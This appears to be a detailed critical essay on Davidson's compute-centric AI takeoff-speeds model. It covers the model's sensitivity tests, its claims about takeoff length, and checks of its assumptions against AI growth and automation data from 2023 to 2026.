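*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* adds that changing one input while the rest stay at their defaults can be misleading if its effect depends on the values of the others. (The reviewer is probably David Schneider-Joseph, whom *Takeoff speeds report* credits with suggestions for validating the model.)

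With the figures from the slides, the median case takes 2.7 years before rounding. Widening the gap to eight orders of magnitude adds 3.5 years, and slowing the pace to 0.5 orders a year adds 4.3. Adding both increases to the median gives 10.5 years, but making both changes at once gives 16. The extra 5.5 years come from the interaction, because a slower pace adds more time when the gap is wider.

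In Kannegieter's analysis, a heavier parallelisation penalty interacted with the other settings in this way. The length of the delay it caused depended on whether those settings were aggressive or conservative.

The reviewer proposed two kinds of test. The first would change one input many times, each time with a different plausible set of values for the others, and average the effect on takeoff. Doing the same for pairs of inputs would show how they interact. The second would calculate the correlation between takeoff length and each input, or each pair, across all the random runs.

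The averaging test estimates the effect of one input by itself. The correlation also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany that input, which for the AGI requirement means the wider gaps and slower investment that usually come with high requirements. The correlation is therefore more useful for judging how a forecast should change after someone learns that AGI is hard to train, though less useful for explaining why. It requires no new runs, since the existing 10,000 already contain the data. Ranks would work better than raw values here, because the inputs span many orders of magnitude and a few very long takeoffs could dominate an ordinary correlation.

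Neither test can determine which values are right, but both would help critics decide where to focus. The published ranking is a poor guide for that decision if the best guesses are in doubt.

### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI sooner?

Davidson draws two general conclusions about takeoff that critics have examined closely. One is that if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. He reasons that a slow takeoff requires a wide gap between AGI and the first AI that substantially speeds up research. If AGI is no harder than before, this earlier AI must be easier to build, so it arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. When he tested this in the model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years.

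The condition about difficulty matters because slower takeoff can go with later AGI if the training requirement rises as the gap widens. In three scenarios that Davidson compares with Bio Anchors, the training requirement rises from 1e33 to 1e36 to 1e39, the gap widens from three orders of magnitude to four to six, and full automation moves from 2038 to 2044 to 2050.

The critic who read the simulator's source code objects that the conclusion holds only if whatever slows takeoff does not also delay AGI for other reasons. If AI proves hard to fit into most jobs beyond the first 20% of tasks, the gap would widen. Abundant work on automated research tasks might also compensate less for the tasks people still do, and companies might pay only for AI that is cheap to run. The critic represented this in the playground by widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowering rho to -1.25 and turning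 off the trade between training and runtime compute, while keeping the AGI requirement at 1e36. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, contrary to Davidson's rule.

Rough estimates suggest that the lower rho, which weakens AI's help with research, is enough to make AGI later overall, because the other two changes almost cancel. Three more orders of magnitude should add almost four years to takeoff, which by Davidson's exchange rate brings AGI forward by five or six years. Turning off the trade delays AGI by about five years.

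Davidson has a good reply to part of this, which is that turning off the trade makes full automation harder to reach, even though the input labelled "AGI training requirement" stays the same. The critic has therefore changed the difficulty, which must be held fixed under the rule.

But the rule fails without that change too. Takeoff can be slow because AI has a long way to go or because it progresses slowly, and these two causes have opposite effects on the date of AGI. Suppose the largest training run today is 3e24 FLOP, AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until takeoff starts.

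| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Pace during takeoff (orders a year) | Years until takeoff | Length of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Wider gap | 6 | 0.8 | 11 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| Slower progress | 4 | 0.6 | 15 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Both | 6 | 0.6 | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Davidson's rule describes the second row. In the last row, which resembles the critic's scenario, takeoff lasts twice as long and full automation still comes a year later. Slow adoption of early AI, which Davidson lists among the model's omissions, is a simple example of the third row.

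However, the critic goes too far in requiring the causes of slow takeoff and late AGI to be roughly independent. In the table, a gap of six orders of magnitude brings full automation forward as long as the pace stays above 0.67, so the pace can fall by up to a sixth before the rule gives the wrong answer. Davidson only needs an argument that these causes are not strongly connected, but he does not give one.

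The simulator probably also makes the effect look too strong. In this simple calculation, a takeoff that is 2.5 years longer brings full automation forward by only 1.5 years, whereas Davidson's exchange rate would give almost four years. One likely reason is that the code spreads tasks across levels of difficulty in a way that makes wake-up even easier to reach when the gap widens.

### Can takeoff last more than ten years?

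Davidson's other general conclusion is that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet was doubling every 10 to 16 months and FLOP per dollar was doubling every two and a half years, and he expects faster progress once AI can do 20% of tasks. If ten years of such progress can't take AI from 20% to 100%, then 100% must be much harder than 20%. He thought even 20% was a long way off, since AI was earning less than $100 billion a year in early 2023. In the playground, he found it hard to produce a takeoff of over ten years without raising the AGI requirement to at least 1e38 FLOP.

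Davidson also puts this as a conflict between three beliefs: that AI will be enormously valuable before AGI, that AGI does not require an extremely large training run, and that decades will pass between AI becoming that valuable and AGI. If AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, investment should rise and AI should speed up research. Training runs would then grow so quickly that AGI could remain out of reach for long only if it required an extremely large one.

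The first half of the argument gives a lower threshold than 1e38 FLOP. At the best-guess pace of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a ten-year takeoff covers eight orders. Davidson thinks that 1e27 FLOP is not enough to automate 20% of tasks, so a takeoff that long would require AGI to need more than 1e35. Raising the threshold to 1e38 depends on his second point, that the 20% mark is far away, at around 1e30. The critic says progress since the report has made this point more doubtful.

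Part of the higher threshold also comes from the code. If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the simulator's curve implies that AI can perform 1% of tasks at about 2e24 FLOP. Developers had already passed that level, so the random runs would exclude this combination. The critic's modified curve spreads the easier tasks over a fixed range. On that curve, AGI could require 1e36 FLOP with a gap of 8.5 orders of magnitude without conflicting with the AI of 2023, and takeoff would last more than ten years at the usual pace. So 1e38 FLOP should not be treated as a general limit, even by people who accept that compute drives AI progress.

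Davidson's conclusion also assumes that AI helps a reasonable amount with research. Without that help, crossing the best-guess gap takes 12 years in the simulator, which exceeds the ten-year limit at 1e36. But AI would only have to shorten takeoff by a sixth to meet the limit, and in Davidson's best-guess run it shortens takeoff by more than half. His conclusion could therefore hold even if bottlenecks were much stronger than he assumes.

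The critic offers a different kind of exception, in which the easiest tasks are simple to automate but the harder ones need high-quality data that nobody has. Progress stalls, investors lose interest and takeoff lasts for decades, even though AGI never required very much compute. Davidson could answer that investors are unlikely to give up on a technology that could add $10 trillion a year to the economy, when spending on hardware research was about $100 billion and on AI software research about $20 billion. That is a persuasive argument about spending on AI products, but less so about spending on larger training runs if those runs have stopped producing better AI.

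He could also say that a shortage of data helps make AGI "very hard to develop". That would preserve the conclusion, but if difficulty includes anything that could delay AGI for a long time, then it is true almost by definition that long takeoffs happen only when AGI is difficult. The version that mentions 1e38 FLOP is more informative, but the critic's example is an exception to it.

The critic also suspects that the argument is circular. Davidson's claims about fast progress and the distance to 20% can't be used to defend the model if they come from it, and the critic asks where else they come from. This objection mostly fails, because the doubling times are measurements and the distance to 20% comes from AI revenue, so neither depends on the simulator. The prediction that progress will speed up does rely on the same reasoning as the model, but the argument only requires that progress not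 slow down much.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives two reasons to doubt that premise. Developers can't keep increasing the share of the world's chips they devote to training, and hardware may approach its physical limits. Both limits are more likely to apply if the 20% mark takes a long time to reach.

### From the simulator to the world

These objections reflect the critic's more general argument that a result from the simulator is evidence about the world only if the simulator combines its inputs in roughly the way the world does. Davidson would have to state and defend the assumptions that connect the simulator to the world, and say when the model should be reliable. Someone who models a situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, can first check that there are at least two people who want different things and act roughly rationally.

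To show what goes wrong without such assumptions, the critic imagines a forecaster who predicts how many meals people will eat next week by multiplying their number of children by a random number. The forecaster then warns that the estimate will be too low if people are hungrier than usual and too high if they are poorer. These corrections are pointless because there was no reason to trust the estimate. The critic thinks Davidson's discussion of how missing factors bias his results has the same weakness.

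The comparison is partly unfair, because the meal forecast has no connection to eating, while most parts of the simulator have some independent support. Davidson fitted the research functions to decades of data, and economists use similar production functions to study automation. The weakness is in how the parts behave together under conditions that have never existed. The invited reviewer thinks the report is close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, but compares it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and warns that the assumed formulas could be "completely off".

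The simulator assumes that lambda, an exponent in its formula, stays the same however large the research effort becomes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that models of this kind leave out an essential factor, which is how quickly technology improves people's ability to use more research effort at once. Epoch still expects automated research to produce an explosion in technology, but considers the usual case for predicting its timing incomplete. Choosing a different lambda in the playground can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether lambda should be constant.

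The critic's demand is therefore reasonable, particularly for conclusions that Davidson recommends to people who reject his framework. The simulator can still reasonably inform some forecasts, because a person who ignores it also has to guess how far AI must improve and how quickly it will do so, and will usually make some of the same assumptions without writing them down. Doubt about the formulas alone is a reason to widen the range of possible takeoff lengths in both directions, rather than to favour long takeoffs.

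The critic points out that simpler models would be easier to check, and Davidson's later work has moved towards them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses four main inputs: the initial boost from automating research, the returns to software research (r), the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour (the parallelisation penalty). Because r and the parallelisation penalty were already disputed, the simpler model has not removed those disagreements.

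### Three years and ten years

The critics are right that the forecast depends on disputed inputs, as Davidson himself says. The estimates in his slides range from six months to 16 years, and he warns that new arguments could easily change his probabilities. Showing that another input changes the result therefore adds little unless the critic also gives a reason to prefer the new value.

A stronger criticism is that the median takeoff time is sensitive to how the model is run. It is 2.9 years in the main set of runs, 1.7 with a lower training requirement, and 3.6 on the development site that hosts *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The single best-guess run gives about five years. All of these choices are defensible, so the model gives little basis for telling a three-year takeoff from a five-year one.

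The claim that the evidence gives no support at all to a short takeoff is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on what counts as short. The table lists the length of takeoff in years for different gaps and average paces.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 0.33 a year (simulator without AI's help) | 0.8 a year (best-guess run) | 1 a year (decade before 2023) | 1.3 a year (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
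| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 18 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 6.2 |

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, a takeoff of about three years requires AI to progress faster than it did in the decade before the report. The extra speed has to come from AI's help with research. Nobody could measure that help in 2023, and it depends on several of the inputs critics dispute. A takeoff of under ten years is easier to defend, because even a gap of eight orders would take only eight years to close at the earlier pace. Takeoff would last longer than ten years only if progress slowed considerably or the gap were wider than almost anyone in this debate has proposed.

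Progress could slow down, since part of the earlier pace came from rapid growth in spending that can't continue indefinitely. Davidson personally estimates a 20% chance that takeoff lasts more than ten years.

The best outside evidence for a long takeoff comes from games. The research group AI Impacts found that programs took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson accepts that this should make people sceptical of any method that predicts AI will cross the human range in most valuable work within ten years. To explain the conflict, he suggests that investment in game programs grew more slowly, that the programs did not help to design their successors, and that only the narrow range of paid players matters for his forecast. But he allows that the gap might be at the high end of his estimates, and he lists the conflict among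 the questions that most need further work.

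## Testing the simulator against what happened

Almost four years have passed since Davidson posted his draft, long enough to compare the simulator's early years with what happened. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* lists the lack of any such check as a fault of medium severity in the model. The reviewer accepts that validation is difficult and that a model can be useful without it, and suggests three tests without much enthusiasm for any of them.

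One test is to start the simulator in 2012 and compare its predictions with the next ten years. A rough version needs no code. With the playground's original settings, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year before wake-up, or four orders of magnitude in a decade, whereas it actually grew by about ten. A fair test would also reset the starting point, because developers in 2012 used a tiny share of the world's chips and had more room to expand. But even a perfectly accurate prediction would reveal little about takeoff, because AI took over almost no work between 2012 and 2022, so the gap, the substitution parameter and AI's help with research would hardly have affected the result.

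Another test is to weight tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020. Machine translation, for example, may get too little weight in 2020 because software had already made it cheap. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests, as a more extreme case, that machines may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that bring us nowhere near automating the rest. With 1700 weights, the transition from 20% to 100% automation began long ago and still isn't over. Moving the weights by ten or twenty years should matter much less, but measuring the effect would require new runs.

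The last test is to pick out the model's earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, so that people learn early whether to trust it. Davidson's published dates are too spread out to help much. Full automation had not arrived by December 2026, which rules out about 4% of his main random runs and about a tenth of those with the lower training requirement. Discarding those runs barely changes the median date in either set. His assumptions about growth are easier to check.

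### Growth since 2023

In early 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, looked back at Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which took its growth rates from Epoch's data. The table compares those rates with the simulator's original settings.

| Quantity | Simulator | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in the largest run | 2.5x a year | 10.7x a year |
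| Spending on the largest run | 1.9x a year | About 2.5x a year |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years or more | Doubles every 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Software efficiency | Doubles about every 2.5 years | Doubles about every 8 months |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years after wake-up | Probably doubles about every year |
| People in software research | 20% more each year | No direct figure |

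The chip figure is a rough inference. Epoch estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If each dollar bought about 35% more computation, spending must have grown about 1.9-fold.

Over four years, growth of 10.7x a year multiplies effective compute by about 13,000, and growth of 2.5x multiplies it by 39. AI developers covered in four years a distance that the simulator's original settings would take about ten years to cover. (Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x a year. That is probably a slip, since it is also his figure for the real growth of physical compute, with no software progress included.)

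Measured in orders of magnitude, effective compute grew about 2.6 times as fast as the simulator predicted. Some later forecasts erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked a detailed scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped to write. It found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The scenario contained many dated, checkable predictions of the kind the reviewer wanted from Davidson.

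Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on the ImageNet study and then lowered the rate it found, as Davidson did after her. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already used up the simple improvements. The invited reviewer had anticipated this by arguing that better algorithms help more in larger training runs, which implies that efficiency should double faster on tasks that need more compute.

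Software explains only part of the difference, although Alexander thinks correcting this one number would have brought Bio Anchors very close. In Davidson's simulator, raising software growth from 1.3x to 3x a year raises total growth from 2.5x to about 5.8x, well short of 10.7x. Most of the remaining difference comes from spending and cheaper computation. Training runs also lasted longer, which both forecasts ignored.

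The table has no figure for research staff, so it is hard to say why software improved so quickly. If research labour grew by the assumed 20% a year, tripling efficiency each year would require research returns of about 5.5, above the range in Davidson's random runs. Crox kept the returns at 1.25 and assumed that research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year. Those inputs include compute for experiments, which has certainly grown faster than staff, but Crox chose the 2.4-fold figure to reproduce the observed progress and did not measure it. Both versions fit the past, but they predict different outcomes when AI supplies the extra labour.

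Like Davidson, many forecasters expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

### What faster growth does to the forecast

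Alexander says Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it uses Epoch's numbers, but Crox's results depended on which inputs were changed. Epoch's growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then cut the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, which moved the date to late 2028. The average over three scenarios was 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on an estimate of how much AI research late-2024 systems could automate, and acknowledges that the estimate is hard to ground in data. So measured growth accounts for about half of the change, and the rest depends on that judgment. Agreement with other current forecasts of 2030, which Alexander mentions, doesn't validate the result either, because 2030 hasn't happened yet.

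Takeoff should also be shorter if software keeps improving at the recorded rate. In Davidson's simple calculation without AI's help, effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once developers can no longer raise the share of chips in the largest run, with software contributing about 0.13. At the recorded rate, software would contribute 0.48, raising the total to about 0.74. Four orders of magnitude would then take about five and a half years even with no further growth in the share of chips, compared with Davidson's eight years with some growth in that share. However, part of the recorded software progress came from using better designs in ever larger runs, so it would probably slow when the runs grow more slowly.

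Effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year before takeoff, which is faster than the average of 0.8 in the model's best-guess run during takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation. Davidson wrote in 2023 that growth during takeoff would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold. Growth has already passed fivefold a year without AI doing most of the research.

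### Has wake-up happened?

According to Alexander, the best-guess run reaches wake-up, at 6% of tasks, around 2034. But Davidson himself thought AI might already be adding more than $3 trillion a year to world output by 2030.

After wake-up, the simulator raises the share of chips in the largest run by 72% a year and doubles chip spending every three years. Together, these increase spending on the largest run about 2.6-fold a year, close to the recorded growth of about 2.5-fold. By that measure, wake-up has happened, and investors increased spending before there was proof that AI had reached 6%.

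Davidson expected investment after wake-up to grow as fast as possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year, and he compared the change to wartime production. In early 2025, Crox judged that the hundreds of billions of dollars companies had announced fell short of this, and that the AI boom had not yet greatly increased the world's output of chips. Much of the growth since then could have come from AI taking a larger share of the chips already being made.

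The simulator cannot represent an investment surge that arrives before its trigger, because it ties investment to what AI can already do. Investors also pay for what they expect AI to do later. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and calls its investment assumptions "hacky".

An early surge brings the 20% mark closer but may leave less room for acceleration later. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could raise the largest run's share of the world's computation by three or four orders of magnitude, and that only one or two would remain by 2030. This increase supplies one of the four orders of magnitude in his eight-year calculation. If developers have already made the full increase before takeoff starts, the same calculation gives ten years, unless faster software progress makes up the difference.

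### Revenue, productivity and freelance work

To find out whether AI has passed 6%, we would need to measure the share, by value, of 2020's cognitive tasks that organisations could profitably hand to AI within a year. Nobody collects that figure, and the available substitutes can be wrong by large factors.

Davidson used revenue in 2023 to infer that AI could do less than 1% of tasks, where 1% is worth about $500 billion a year. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. That equals 0.2% of tasks if customers pay as much for AI as they would for people, 2% if they pay a tenth as much, and 6% if they pay a thirtieth. Competition between AI companies pushes the price down, so revenue can stay small while AI takes over much of the work. But some revenue comes from uses that replace no paid work, such as help with homework.

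Productivity statistics have the opposite weakness, because they reflect only the AI that companies have adopted. If AI took over 6% of tasks and only matched the people who used to do them, output would rise by about 6.4% once those people had moved to other work. Spread over five years, that is about 1.25 percentage points a year, which ordinary changes in growth could easily hide. If companies had not adopted the AI, the statistics would show no gain at all, even though the simulator would already count the tasks as automatable.

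Davidson's definition leaves out some barriers to using AI. In a discussion of the 2023 draft, he explained that AI might count as able to automate all AI research even if people didn't use it that way solely because they didn't trust it. Statistics on actual use could not detect that capability.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing what AI can do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

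These percentages are not shares of the economy's tasks. Freelance projects are unusually self-contained, and the index doesn't weight them by the value of similar work in 2020. Partly completed projects also count for nothing. Suppose each project has ten steps and the agent must get every one right. A score of 2.5% then means the agent gets each step right 69% of the time, and a score of 41.3% means 92%. A moderate improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on whole projects. An employer who gave the agent only the steps it does well could have used it much earlier.

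If the index measured this kind of work fairly, 41.3% would be enough for wake-up as long as such work made up at least 15% of the value of all cognitive tasks. That share is plausible because many office jobs consist largely of computer work, but these jobs also depend on meetings and knowledge of the company that a freelance brief leaves out.

### Research tasks and the bottom of the curve

A company's speed of research tests the simulator more directly, because automation is supposed to change that speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI speeds up Anthropic's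 progress by a factor of 1.7.

Davidson expected AI to be speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 when takeoff began, and METR's estimate of 1.7 is near the top of that range. His automation formula gives the lowest and highest speed-ups for any share of tasks automated. Under that formula, a speed-up of 1.7 implies that AI has automated between 16% and 41% of research tasks, and METR's full range implies between 7% and 58%. Anthropic could therefore be below the 20% at which takeoff in research starts, or almost halfway from there to full automation. These figures ignore the parallelisation penalty, which would raise them, and they describe one company that uses some of the world's best AI.

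Even the lowest of them contradicts the best-guess run. Starting from 3e24 FLOP, growth of 2.5x a year reaches only about 1e26 by late 2026. In the code, AI can't automate any tasks in the general economy below 1e30 FLOP, and research is only slightly easier to automate. The simulator therefore predicted almost no automation of research by now.

Correcting the growth rate alone may not fix this. At 10.7x a year, 3e24 FLOP becomes about 4e28 in four years, and the roughly 3e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 becomes about 4e29. Both are still below the bottom of the curve. Allowing more fully for software progress between 2020 and 2022 could raise the higher figure to about 3.5e30, where the curve gives almost 5%.

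The curve probably sets the compute requirement for the easiest tasks too high, and there are two ways to lower it. Crox keeps the curve's shape and lowers the whole curve, so that AGI needs far less than 1e36 FLOP. The other way is to lengthen the climb from 1% to 20% of tasks, which Davidson thought realistic. If that climb spans four orders of magnitude, 1% of tasks requires 1e28 FLOP and AGI can still require 1e36. The record so far doesn't show which is right, yet AGI needs about 5,000 times as much compute in the second case as in Crox's.

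Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the simulator have done much better. When Davidson's draft appeared, Kokotajlo lowered the AGI requirement to 3e29 FLOP and the gap to two orders of magnitude, and doubled the returns to software research. With these settings, the simulator projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with an explosive acceleration in mid-2028. Crox's estimate for late 2024 was 2.5%, with a range from 1% to 10%, and the 2026 projection of 32% lies inside the range implied by METR's central estimate.

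This is the closest the simulator has come to a successful early prediction. It supports Kokotajlo's inputs over Davidson's, at least for the dates, but the evidence is a judgment and a wide estimate that the model's own formula converted into a share of tasks. The evidence also covers only the approach to takeoff and its early part. A low requirement with a gap of four orders of magnitude might have passed the same test and would predict a longer takeoff.

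Forecasters still have no agreed way to measure automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they used to predict automated coding from time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do by how long those tasks take people. They found it unclear what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, with revenue as another method.

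Someone could also test the forecast by discarding those of Davidson's 10,000 runs in which spending, hardware and software grew too slowly between 2023 and 2026 to match measured growth, and seeing how long takeoff lasts in the rest. This test wouldn't require anyone to decide what share of tasks AI can do.

### Later verdicts on the model

Kokotajlo called Davidson's model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff" in a review for LessWrong's annual vote on posts from 2023. The results came out on 6 February 2025, so he probably wrote it that winter. The praise is relative, as "unfortunately" suggests, and it came from someone who had given Davidson feedback and written most of the description of the framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. By August 2026 he and his colleagues were using a model of their own.

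The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared Davidson's model with GATE, a later model from Epoch, in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. His undated review was based on about three hours of reading. He thought GATE better modelled how companies earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories, but he objected that it effectively left out AI that is faster or more capable than people. He considered this omission fatal for questions about takeoff. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely.

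Greenblatt also wrote that Davidson's report was much better aimed at AI forecasters. He was judging its focus and presentation, and did not say that its numbers were more accurate. His objections suggest why a newer model with more economic detail had not replaced it.

Alexander credits Cotra with seeing in Bio Anchors that compute would drive progress and that people could measure it in a fairly regular way, but he concludes that one badly estimated input can ruin a forecast. He would have liked a formal analysis with a range for each growth rate, since Cotra used single values for some. Ranges help only if they are wide enough and centred in roughly the right place, though. Davidson used ranges, and his median was still 2043.

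The lesson about a single input also assumes that the forecasters would have left the other inputs unchanged. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date seemed reasonable again. Nobody can check this, but it is a reason not to give a model full credit for the forecast it would have produced with one correction.

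The training requirement is the input most open to that kind of adjustment. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog, quotes an objection by David Schneider-Joseph, who probably also wrote the invited review. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

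Fast software progress makes this problem worse. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, an estimate that describes algorithms from ten years earlier or later is wrong by a factor of 14. If they triple in efficiency every year, it is wrong by a factor of about 59,000. The invited reviewer had also doubted the brain comparison. He or she thought that artificial networks might match the brain with 1% as many connections, which would have put such networks within a factor of ten of the AI systems of the time.

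Davidson's later work gives some idea of what he would do differently. The simpler model he published with Houlden in 2025 begins when AI has automated AI research, so it doesn't need a training requirement, an effective FLOP gap or a wake-up. Those are the parts of the simulator that have become hardest to defend or test since 2023. But the newer model covers only what happens after AI can do the research, and it doesn't replace the three-year estimate of how long AI takes to get there from 20%.
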